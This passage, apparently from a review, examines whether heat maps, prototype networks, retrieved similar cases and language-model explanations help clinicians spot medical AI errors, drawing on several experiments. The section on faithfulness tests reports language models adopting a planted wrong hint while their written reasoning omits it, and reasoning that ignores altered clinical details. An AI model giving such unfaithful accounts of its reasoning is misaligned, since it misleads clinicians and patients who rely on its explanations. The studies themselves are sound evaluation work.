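Doctors also corrected poor advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the treatment the patients had received, but the system did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care doctors six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendations. Doctors who received a less prescriptive type of advice did worse, at 42.9%.

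These results differ greatly from those of the respiratory-failure trial, in which biased predictions did serious damage. One likely reason is that critical-care doctors know a great deal about sepsis treatment and can judge a dose without knowing where it came from. An extreme dose is also easier to reject than a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A hospital should therefore not assume that clinicians who catch dramatic errors will also catch subtle ones, with or without an explanation.

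### A review with 23 favourable studies

The wider literature appears much more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations for medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 found a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

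The review doesn't report how many of the 23 studies had a prediction-only group. It includes comparisons with either AI without an explanation or no AI at all, and counts the results together, so some of the benefits may come from the predictions alone.

At least one of the 23 has this problem, even though it included a prediction-only condition. Thirty-five neurosurgeons assessed brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive results. But accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction alone, and the further 0.8-point rise with the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons were wrong in 31% of the changes they made in response to the heat maps.

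Heat maps did no better in the review's other comparisons of explained and unexplained predictions. Adding coloured maps to predictions did not improve the diagnoses of 16 orthopaedic specialists. In a breast-cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the researchers added maps of the tumour's location to a simple display of the AI's output. Forty-five emergency doctors who used a model with Grad-CAM heat maps on real patients with suspected COVID-19 did not change their diagnoses.

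Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested the effect that matters most for safety, whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both favourable studies went beyond ordinary heat maps, one by showing similar cases and the other by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

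A larger experiment recorded 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Ud Din and colleagues discuss it separately because its designers had drawn the explanations by hand. Heat maps, with or without added numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

Nearly two thirds of the studies in the review also involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. The review leaves out the respiratory-failure trial and the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, both larger than any study it includes. Its 23 favourable results are therefore weak evidence that explanations improve decisions, and hardly any evidence that they help clinicians catch errors.

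Newer systems often combine several explanations, which makes their effects even harder to separate. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that shows a patient's risk over time, the main risk factors, comparisons with other patients and a recommendation written by a language model. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians reported less mental effort and more confidence when they used it. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively than junior ones, often to challenge the system's reasoning, which is the behaviour a safety measure needs. However, the participants' accuracy was about the same as in the baseline condition.

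### Why the explanations may have failed

These disappointing results have several possible causes, which call for different remedies. If clinicians lacked training or time, a hospital could provide more, but neither would help them find an error that the explanation does not show.

**The explanations were weak.** Heat maps do not show what the model detected, and a list of important data items does not show whether the model interpreted them correctly. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation was very simple, and several of their doctors commented that the data items it listed did not make physiological sense. A chart showed the sleep professionals that the model relied most on breathing movements and pulse, although the official rules require a brief awakening to be visible in the brain waves. The professionals could not find out whether the model was using the wrong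 signals or the method that computed the chart was misleading.

Better explanations might help more. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians given a wrong recommendation scored highest when it came with prescribing rules, which they could check against what they knew about the patient. But their lead over clinicians who saw no explanation was small and could have been due to chance. More detail doesn't necessarily help, since it made clinicians in the breast-cancer experiment less accurate.

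**The clinicians may not have known how to read the explanations.** The participants in the respiratory-failure trial were not radiologists, and some may not have realised that a highlighted region was irrelevant. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation, as 27 ophthalmologists often did when one study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues tested them on six types of AI output.

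General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough to help clinicians judge a model's recommendations. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar. The more familiar clinicians were more confident, but their choices were slightly worse. They may have learned to distrust models in general without learning to recognise a bad recommendation.

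Specific training might work better, but the evidence is limited. The sleep professionals watched a video, practised on a full recording and read instructions for interpreting the feature scores, yet they still accepted many false suggestions. None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training to test whether it helps.

Clinicians either had too little time to study the explanations or did not use the time they had. Doctors in the intensive-care prescribing experiment averaged 83 seconds per patient with an explanation and 79 seconds with only the recommended dose. Four seconds is not long enough to question a model's reasoning, and the difference could be chance. Nobody rushed the doctors in the simulated ward, but they still did not study the explanations more closely when the advice was dangerous. Extra time may not help if clinicians have no reason to spend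 it on the explanation.

Some people also use a model to save time. One of the eight sleep professionals, when given the model's suggestions from the start, checked only the stretches of the recording that the model had highlighted. A professional who works this way can reject a false suggestion but will never find an awakening that the model missed, however well the highlighted stretches are explained.

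**The explanations may have shown no sign of the error.** This can't explain the respiratory-failure trial, where the heat maps visibly highlighted the wrong places, but it could explain much of the rest. In the experiments with antidepressants and simulated sepsis patients, the researchers made up the recommendations, so there was no model calculation whose faults an explanation could reveal. Those experiments can show whether an explanation makes bad advice more or less persuasive, but not how often clinicians would spot a real model's mistake if the explanation revealed it.

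Real models make some errors that show in the explanation and some that don't. Chapagai and colleagues found that correct and false findings on chest X-rays had equally concentrated heat maps at the hospital that supplied the training data, so the maps for many false findings may show nothing unusual. Experts could sort a real model's mistakes by whether the explanation shows any sign of the fault, and an experiment could then test clinicians on both kinds. If clinicians missed even the mistakes with visible signs, better training or a clearer display might help. If they missed only the mistakes without visible signs, the hospital would need a source of information other than the model.

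## Showing clinicians typical or similar cases

A doctor looking at a heat map has to guess what the model found in the bright area, but a doctor shown an earlier patient's X-ray beside the new one can at least compare the two. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that such comparisons suit clinicians, who often recall typical cases when making judgements. Clinicians also seem able to verify a comparison for themselves, which Fok and Weld considered necessary for an explanation to improve decisions. But even if a doctor confirms that two X-rays look alike, the diagnosis could still be wrong.

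### Four kinds of case

If a model predicts that a lump on a mammogram is cancer, the screen could show the doctor any of four kinds of earlier case.

A prototype represents a whole type of case. For example, a lump with spiky edges might represent many cancers. The model compares every new patient with the same limited set of prototypes. Similar-case retrieval instead searches the whole collection for each patient and returns the most similar stored cases, so two women whose cancers look different would get different cases.

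Influential training cases are those that most changed the prediction by being in the training data. Measuring a case's influence exactly requires removing it, retraining the model and seeing how far the prediction moves, so software usually estimates it instead. An influential case need not resemble the patient. That makes influence useful for debugging, and Jia and colleagues used it to decide which ventilator records to leave out, but a doctor could easily mistake an influential case for a similar one. Festor and colleagues showed doctors on their simulated ward the three most influential training cases together with three other kinds of explanation, so the effect of the cases alone is unknown.

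An atypical case is one that the prototypes represent poorly. For example, some breast cancers have smooth edges and look harmless. When one of these appears beside the usual smooth, benign prototype, the doctor can see that smooth edges do not rule out cancer. Developers would include atypical cases to raise doubt, whereas prototypes and similar cases often support whatever the model predicted.

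### How retrieval works

In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The system looks for brief spikes that are a sign of epilepsy. Eight specialists had examined each one-second recording for a spike and disagreed about 81% of the recordings. Each recording's label is the share of specialists who saw a spike.

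The system makes a prediction in four steps:

1. **Encode.** A neural network called an encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, its embedding. Training adjusts the encoder so that recordings with similar labels tend to get similar numbers. The system encodes all 12,411 training recordings in advance, and the new recording when it arrives.
2. **Compare.** The system calculates how similar the new recording is to every stored one. It compares the embeddings and three simpler properties, including how much the signal varies, and gives more weight to the electrodes where a spike seems likely.
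3. **Rank.** It keeps the ten most similar recordings.
4. **Average.** The prediction is the average of their ten labels. If the average is 0.6, the system predicts that 60% of specialists would see a spike.

The ten recordings produce the prediction, so a screen showing all of them with their labels would faithfully explain the last step. Developers can also add retrieval to an ordinary model, so that the software looks up similar cases after the model has made its prediction. These cases are a post-hoc explanation, and removing them would not change the prediction.

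### How a prototype network works

A prototype network also encodes and compares, but it uses far fewer reference cases and learns how much each should count. Its score for a diagnosis is

score = Σ wₖ × similarity(z, pₖ),

where z is the new patient's embedding, pₖ is the embedding of prototype k, and wₖ is the weight that training has given that prototype.

Suppose the encoder describes each lump with two numbers. The new lump is at (4, 5), a cancer prototype is at (4, 4), and a benign prototype is at (1, 1). The new lump's straight-line distance is 1 to the cancer prototype and 5 to the benign one. A simple way to convert distance into similarity is 1 ÷ (1 + distance), which is 1 for lumps with identical numbers and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

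| Step | Cancer prototype | Benign prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the new lump | 1 | 5 |
| Similarity | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Weight towards cancer | +6 | −3 |
| Contribution to the score | +3.0 | −0.5 |

The score is 2.5. The usual conversion to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), gives a 92% chance of cancer. The two contributions add up exactly to the score, so a screen that displayed both would show all of this part of the calculation.

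Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a full-sized network of this kind for patients in intensive care (*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, 2024). It sorts EEGs into six classes: seizures, four seizure-like patterns that may also harm the brain, and everything else. The encoder turns each 50-second recording into a list of 1,275 numbers, and the network measures similarity by the angle between two lists instead of the distance. The network has 45 prototypes, including five for each class. The other 15 cover each possible pair of classes, because many recordings fall between two patterns.

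These prototypes start as lists of numbers that training can adjust, and they match no real recording. At intervals during training, the software replaces each one with the embedding of the most similar real recording, chosen from 10,641 that at least 20 experts had labelled. Bektaş and Gönen also prefer prototypes that are real patients, because the clinician can then look at an actual medical record. The York team's worry about confidentiality would apply to any hospital that showed clinicians these records.

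The closest prototype does not always matter most. For one recording that Barnett and colleagues use as an illustration, the three closest prototypes had these values:

| Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The least similar of the three prototypes contributed most to the prediction. A screen with room for only one could show either the most similar prototype or the one that contributed most, and a doctor would need to know which.

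### Cases that the screen leaves out

Suppose a system retrieves the ten stored cases most similar to the patient's lump, and six of them were malignant. If the screen shows only those six, under a heading such as "similar cases", the doctor sees six cancers out of six, and evidence that was close to evenly split looks unanimous. Checking each case would not reveal the omission, because every case shown really is similar and really was cancer.

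A developer might illustrate a prediction of cancer with only cancers because it seems natural, without meaning to mislead anyone. But leaving out the four benign lumps defeats the purpose of a safety measure, because they are the best available sign that the prediction could be wrong. The full version of Barnett and colleagues' software handles this better by letting the user see either the closest prototypes of any class or the closest one from each of the three highest-scoring classes.

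Even the full count of six in ten is not a 60% risk of cancer. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The collection may also contain a much larger share of cancers than the clinic does, because developers often add extra examples of rare diseases. If half the stored lumps were malignant but only 5% of the clinic's are, six in ten would correspond to a risk of roughly 7%:

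odds = (6 ÷ 4) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.08.

This calculation assumes that the stored cancers and benign lumps resemble those seen in the clinic. A doctor who sees six cancers and four benign lumps is unlikely to do the calculation, so the screen should show a risk adjusted for the clinic alongside the cases.

Prototype networks can omit evidence in a similar way. Nicolson and colleagues tested a fetal-age model with 65 prototypes, far too many to show a clinician. They removed the smaller weights and retrained the model so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%. This is a sensible compromise, but showing only those four still leaves out a fifth of the reasoning on average.

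A list of the closest cases can also hide the fact that none of them closely resembles the patient. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging research up to November 2026, that these methods assume every new patient will resemble at least one prototype. A rare disease or an unfamiliar scanner can make this assumption false. Suppose the lump in the worked example had been at (9, 16), which is 13 units from the cancer prototype and 17 from the benign one. The similarities would be only 0.07 and 0.06, but the network would still predict a 57% chance of cancer and show the cancer prototype as the best match.

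If the screen also showed the similarity of 0.07, the doctor could see that this was a poor match, provided they knew what a normal value was. This might help with patients from the ethnic group missing from the York team's data, for whom the clinician's best hope was to notice that no displayed case resembled the patient. Few researchers have developed the idea, and only four of the 101 studies that Le and colleagues analysed in detail include an explicit way to detect or reject patients unlike the training data. In 98 of the 101, each prototype is a single point, with no record of how much patients of that type usually vary. Without that record, it is hard to interpret a distance of 5, which might be ordinary for a disease with many appearances but alarming for one that always looks the same.

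### Close in the model, different to a doctor

An encoder can learn shortcuts like any other model, and may place two mammograms close together because both have the same hospital's tag. Le and colleagues describe prototypes that represent text markers, image edges or coloured patches stuck to the skin. Developers can crop the images to remove such features. They can also penalise prototypes that represent healthy tissue, if experts have first marked the diseased areas, or set the weights of bad prototypes to zero, if someone can recognise them.

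A box drawn around part of an image may also mislead. In a deep network, the numbers that describe a small patch usually depend on the surrounding pixels too, so when a doctor sees a box around a lump, the match may have depended partly on something outside the box.

Tang and colleagues tested whether experts agreed with their system about which recordings were alike. For each of 100 recordings, four neurologists and one EEG trainee ranked four possible matches without knowing how each match had been chosen. Three were the top choices of different models, and the fourth was a random recording with the same label.

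| Source of the match | How often experts ranked it first |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' retrieval system | 47.4% |
| An earlier retrieval method | 37.0% |
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4% |
| Prototype network | 5.2% |

The experts preferred a random recording to the one the prototype network chose. One likely reason is that spikes vary greatly, so a small set of prototypes can't include a good match for each one. The prototype network was still almost as accurate (80.2%) as the new retrieval system (81.2%), and more accurate than the earlier retrieval method (77.2%). An accurate model can therefore choose matches that don't make sense to a doctor.

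The retrieval system did much better, but the test measured only resemblance. The experts made no diagnoses, and they looked only at recordings in which at least three quarters of the specialists had seen a spike. The results can't show whether the matches would help a doctor notice a wrong prediction, especially a false positive.

Barnett and colleagues checked their encoder differently. For each test recording, they found the ten closest others and counted how many had the same majority label. On average, 71% did, compared with 65% for an ordinary network designed for the same task. For seizures, only 31% did, so about seven of the ten nearest recordings had a different label, even though the network was fairly good at ranking seizures above other recordings (AUC 0.87). The data may have contained too few seizures to provide ten close matches.

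These results qualify the claim that a prototype network is an interpretable model. Barnett and colleagues describe its explanations as perfectly faithful, because the similarities and weights on the screen are those that produce the prediction, but they acknowledge that this applies only to the last steps. The similarities depend on the encoder, a large neural network that nobody can read directly. A doctor can see how a similarity score affected the prediction, but still has to infer whether the encoder put two recordings close together because of the height of the waves, the gaps between them or something else.

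### Five levels of evaluation

Le and colleagues recommend testing prototype explanations at five levels:

1. **Does the prototype part of the model affect the prediction?** Some models combine prototypes with an ordinary network. If turning off the prototypes changes nothing, they explain nothing.
2. **Does the highlighted region affect the match?** Removing the region should make the image less similar to the prototype.
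3. **Does the prototype affect the prediction?** Removing the prototype should change the model's output.
4. **Does the prototype mean something to a doctor?** Experts can rate it or compare it with their own markings.
5. **Does the explanation help clinicians?** They should make better decisions with it than with the prediction alone.

The first three tests concern faithfulness. A prototype can pass all three and still be medically meaningless, like the hospital tag. It can also pass the fourth but fail the third, if it is a perfect example of a cancer but had no effect on the prediction.

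Researchers have rarely carried out these tests. Of the 101 studies, 26 explain predictions by showing the user image parts or whole cases, and only four of those test faithfulness. None covers both the second and third levels. Many of the rest show a few hand-picked images or check whether highlighted regions overlap the areas that experts marked. Overlap can show that a prototype matches the right part of the image, but not that it has the right medical meaning.

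Even the fifth level is not enough for a safety measure, because the persuasive explanation in the earlier invented example would pass it even though clinicians caught fewer errors.

### Reading EEGs with a prototype

Barnett and colleagues reported one of the largest improvements in this field. Eight people classified 100 EEG recordings, once with AI help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert, and all received basic training materials. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. They also recognised more of the seizures with help (65%, compared with 45% without).

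The study had no group that saw the model's predictions without a prototype. With AI help, readers saw the patient's recording, one prototype and a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities for the six classes. A reader could have ignored the prototype and chosen the class with the tallest bar. The 24-point gain is therefore the effect of the whole system, and the prototype might account for most or none of it.

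The appendices of an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), include comments from readers. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", another said that the AI was worst at "coming up with comparable eeg", and a third wanted more varied prototypes. These remarks suggest that at least some readers relied on the bar chart and found the prototypes less convincing, but they are too few to be conclusive.

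In other respects, the design was fairly good. The two sessions were two weeks apart, the recordings came in a different order each time, and some readers had AI help in the first session while others had it in the second. The five readers who had help second gained an average of 27 percentage points with it, and the three who had it first gained 20. Practice may have contributed to the difference, but it can't explain why the readers who had help first also did better with it. All eight readers improved with help, by 11 to 39 points.

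The recordings were easier than those on a real ward, because the researchers chose ones on which experts largely agreed and included each class equally often. They also did not report how readers performed on the recordings the model got wrong. If the model did well on these 100 recordings, a reader who accepted every prediction would have scored well too. The study is good evidence that the system helps people who are not EEG experts, but it does not show that a prototype protects patients from the system's mistakes.

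### Estimating fetal age with prototypes

The fetal-age experiment by Nicolson and colleagues separated the effect of the prototypes from that of the predictions. It was the only study Le and colleagues analysed in detail that tested prototype explanations with clinicians. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in the experiment they had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do.

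At the second stage, participants also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks. At the third, they saw training images with highlighted regions that supposedly resembled regions of the new image. The written instructions included the summary "this looks like that".

| Who made the estimate | Average error, in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
| Clinicians with predictions | 15.7 |
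| Clinicians with predictions and prototypes | 14.3 |
| Model alone | 9.4 |

The predictions reduced the error by 7.8 days, a statistically significant improvement. The prototypes reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which could be chance. Nicolson and colleagues compared the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each clinician's error across the two stages is more sensitive, but it gives the same conclusion. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the ten individual changes runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a small harm.

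The clinicians would have done even better by copying the model. With prototypes, their estimates fell within the model's range only 73% of the time, up from 70% with predictions alone. At the third stage, under-reliance was significantly more common than over-reliance. The main problem in this experiment was that people ignored a model that was usually better than they were, so it was a poor test of whether prototypes help clinicians reject bad predictions.

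The effect also varied widely between clinicians. Six made smaller errors with the prototypes and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from a 7.1-day decrease in error to a 4.6-day increase. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the prototypes and on 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions.

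Both of these clinicians may have responded to the prototypes in general instead of using them to judge individual predictions. The first came to follow the model almost every time. This worked because the model was accurate, but it could have done harm with a worse model.

Some clinicians could not see the resemblance that the prototypes were supposed to show. One could not understand why some of the images came from "gestations completely different" from the one on the screen. This was partly because the researchers had allowed each prototype to support several age ranges, since neighbouring ages share many features. Another clinician said the highlighted boxes often bore no relationship to the test image, and that some marked parts of the skull where ultrasound images are too unclear to analyse by eye. If the model used those areas, the explanation was faithful to the model but useless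 to this clinician.

Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve their estimates more, with a correlation of 0.74. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that people knew whether the explanations were helping them. If so, a hospital could let clinicians turn off explanations that don't help them. But the clinicians gave these ratings after the last stage, and with ten people and many possible predictors, some strong correlations will appear by chance. Nothing the researchers had measured beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

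The slight rise in confidence when the clinicians saw the prototypes is no better as evidence. Those who found the explanations helpful gave more low confidence scores as well as more high ones, possibly because they were using the prototypes to decide which estimates to doubt. The study does not show whether they doubted the right ones. The clinicians also became less willing to use such software in their own practice, with average agreement falling from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 after it.

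Every clinician completed the stages in the same order, at least a day apart, so they had already estimated the age of the same fetuses twice before they saw the prototypes. Practice could have produced some or all of the 1.4-day improvement, while boredom could have hidden a larger one.

### Typical X-rays compared with boxes

In 2022, researchers compared prototypes with highlighted regions in a randomised experiment with 220 US doctors. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice presented as coming from an AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The highlighted-region explanations put boxes around the areas that supported the advice. The prototype explanations showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's, with a note that the system had identified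 the two as similar.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with typical X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes did significantly better than those who saw typical X-rays. When it was wrong, those who saw typical X-rays did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, and the experiment may have had too few wrong cases to detect a real one. Both groups did very badly on these cases, though some of the cases may simply have been hard, since no group worked without advice. There was also no group that received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

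If both differences were real, showing typical X-rays would raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lower it by 7.5 points when the advice is right. Since the advice here was right three quarters of the time, showing them would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least nine times as much harm as a rejected correct diagnosis. That is possible for a missed lung cancer, but a hospital would want much stronger evidence of the 2.5-point gain.

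The researchers also measured how quickly doctors agreed with the advice, and they interpret fast agreement as a sign that doctors relied on the advice without checking it. Doctors agreed faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Boxes may be more persuasive because they direct the doctor to one place, where it is easy to see what the advice describes. With a typical X-ray, the doctor has to work out which features the two images share. Comparing them takes longer and might prompt more thought, but it did not clearly help doctors catch errors in this experiment.

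Three radiologists, rather than a model, drew the boxes and chose the typical X-rays for these explanations, so every example was one that an expert considered suitable. A real prototype network might have shown something much less recognisable, as the fetal-age model did. The experiment therefore tested how doctors respond to typical cases under favourable conditions, and it can't show whether a faithful prototype would reveal a real model's mistake.

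The type of explanation had no significant effect on the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses or on how useful they found the advice, so a developer who had asked them to rate the two designs would probably have missed the difference in accuracy. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, urged developers to consider how the form of an explanation might affect reliance on AI advice in a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the experiment.

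## Written explanations from language models

A written explanation states its reasons directly, which a heat map does not. It might say, for example, that a mole is suspicious because its border is irregular. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can write such a sentence for almost any patient and any diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is wrong or the stated reason played no part in reaching it.

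### Explaining itself or explaining another model

Developers can ask a language model for a diagnosis and the reasons for it, or they can have a separate model make the prediction and ask a language model to justify it.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues trained a model to classify photographs of skin as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or as a harmless mole. They gave each photograph and the model's label to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculation, so its explanation could match the classifier's actual basis for the label only by coincidence, even if it described the mole accurately. For example, if the classifier had based its label on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, GPT-4V could still have written about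 the mole's shape and colour.

The instructions also limited GPT-4V to listing reasons for the diagnosis. When the classifier was wrong, the explanation therefore could not include a warning that the photograph looked more like an ordinary mole.

A language model's explanation of its own answer can be faithful. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, while reasons written afterward cannot. Even reasoning that comes first may have no effect, because the question alone may be enough to determine the answer. Researchers test this by changing something and checking whether the reasoning and the answer change with it.

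### Faithfulness tests on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three models released in 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

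The hint was strong, and a model that accepts a user's word is not necessarily reasoning badly. The danger is that the explanation omits the hint. Suppose a referral letter wrongly suggests a blood clot in the lung, and a language model adopts that diagnosis but justifies it by the patient's breathlessness and fast pulse. The hospital doctor would think the model had reached the diagnosis independently, when it had only repeated the letter.

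Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that the model's reasoning steps had used. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the steps often do not determine the prediction. This is weaker evidence than the results with hints, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same answer, and a sound argument can still hold without one of them. Not every irrelevant cue affected the models. Example questions whose right answer was always option B had little influence on the models' next choices.

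In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed medically meaningful details in exam questions and checked whether the models' reasoning took account of them. In one case, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, but the model's reasoning still discussed the acute illness and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, an average of 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

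Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so a model was not necessarily wrong to keep its answer. The main concern is that the reasoning usually failed to mention the new detail, though a good explanation may also omit a detail that makes no difference. Two further tests also gave reason to doubt the explanations. Corrupting the written reasoning left the models' accuracy about the same, and the models did no worse when they answered without any reasoning. These 11 models were small, and the result may not hold for the much larger ones that hospitals can now buy.

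Models can also produce after-the-fact reasons even when the prompt contains no planted hint. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues that found this with ordinary questions, at rates that varied widely between models. In the tests described in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), correct clinical answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones.

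An unfaithful explanation may still help if the reader can check its claims against the patient. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, and knows that some harmless moles have irregular borders too. Most patients don't know this, so Xu, Hu and colleagues tested written explanations on both lay people and doctors.

### What lay people did with written explanations

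*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the preprint gives its details. The 623 lay participants learned the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and practised on examples. Each then judged 12 photographs, half showing melanomas. A real model made the predictions, and it was right for ten photographs and wrong for two, close to its usual accuracy.

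The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed only the model's prediction and confidence. The other three added either a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs or GPT-4V's written reasons. Participants judged each photograph both with and without the model's help. The table shows how much the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All photographs |
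|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Predictions shown with written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, which was 21.1 points. More than two thirds of that loss also occurred when the prediction was shown alone. Adding the explanation increased the gain from correct predictions by about 4.8 points and the loss from incorrect ones by about 6.5 points.

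Neither of those two differences was statistically significant on its own, but a combined test found that the model's correctness affected people's accuracy more when they read written reasons than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). This is reasonable evidence that the text made lay people follow the model more, but the study does not measure precisely how much the text helped when the model was right or hurt when it was wrong.

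The text had the same kind of effect on real people as the persuasive explanation in the earlier invented example. For every 1,000 predictions from a model that is right 83% of the time, adding the text to the prediction would lead to about 40 more correct decisions when the model is right and 11 fewer when it is wrong. This raises average accuracy, but it does more harm than showing the prediction alone if following a wrong prediction is at least 3.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

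The average also combines different results for harmless moles and melanomas. Across all four displays, help from the model raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. On melanomas, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. People raised fewer false alarms, but there is no good evidence that they missed fewer cancers.

The texts rarely contained invented features. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Unusual moles are often lopsided, as melanomas are, so this description doesn't help a reader tell them apart. A reader who checked it could still find it plausible and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

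Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, participants who read text gained about 11 points more than those who saw heat maps, which suggests that they did not need good reasons to be convinced. When the prediction was wrong, even participants who read highly rated texts did 12 points worse than those who saw highly rated heat maps. According to Zewe's MIT account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and those who read text explanations were more confident in their wrong answers.

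Xu and colleagues suggest that text is persuasive because it requires little work from readers. They have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, but a paragraph connects what is in the picture to a conclusion for them. Text may also change what people see, since someone who has just read about an irregular border may see an ambiguous edge as irregular.

They propose similar photographs as a possible alternative for the public, because comparing pictures takes active effort. Their results give this little support. When the prediction was wrong, people who saw similar photographs lost 17.0 points and people who saw only the prediction lost 14.6, though the difference could be due to chance. The result may be partly because the software retrieved only photographs with the same label as the prediction, so people saw no contrary cases.

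### Whether doctors resisted the errors

The same researchers tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. Each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The model's predictions were right for about 79% of the photographs. Seeing a wrong prediction changed the doctors' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, whichever display they used. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors were resilient to the model's errors, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a "firewall".

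The doctors' accuracy was already so low that wrong predictions could not reduce it much. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was right 16.1% of the time. If they were equally accurate without help on the photographs with wrong predictions, and half of them had copied every wrong prediction, the accuracy of their first diagnosis on those photographs would have fallen by only about six points. Most of them would have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The lay participants had only two options, so anyone who followed a wrong prediction gave a wrong answer.

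A fall of six points would also be hard to detect, because only about 40 doctors saw each display and each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions. A better test of resistance would be how often doctors adopted the model's wrong diagnosis, particularly after making a correct one of their own, which changes in accuracy can't show.

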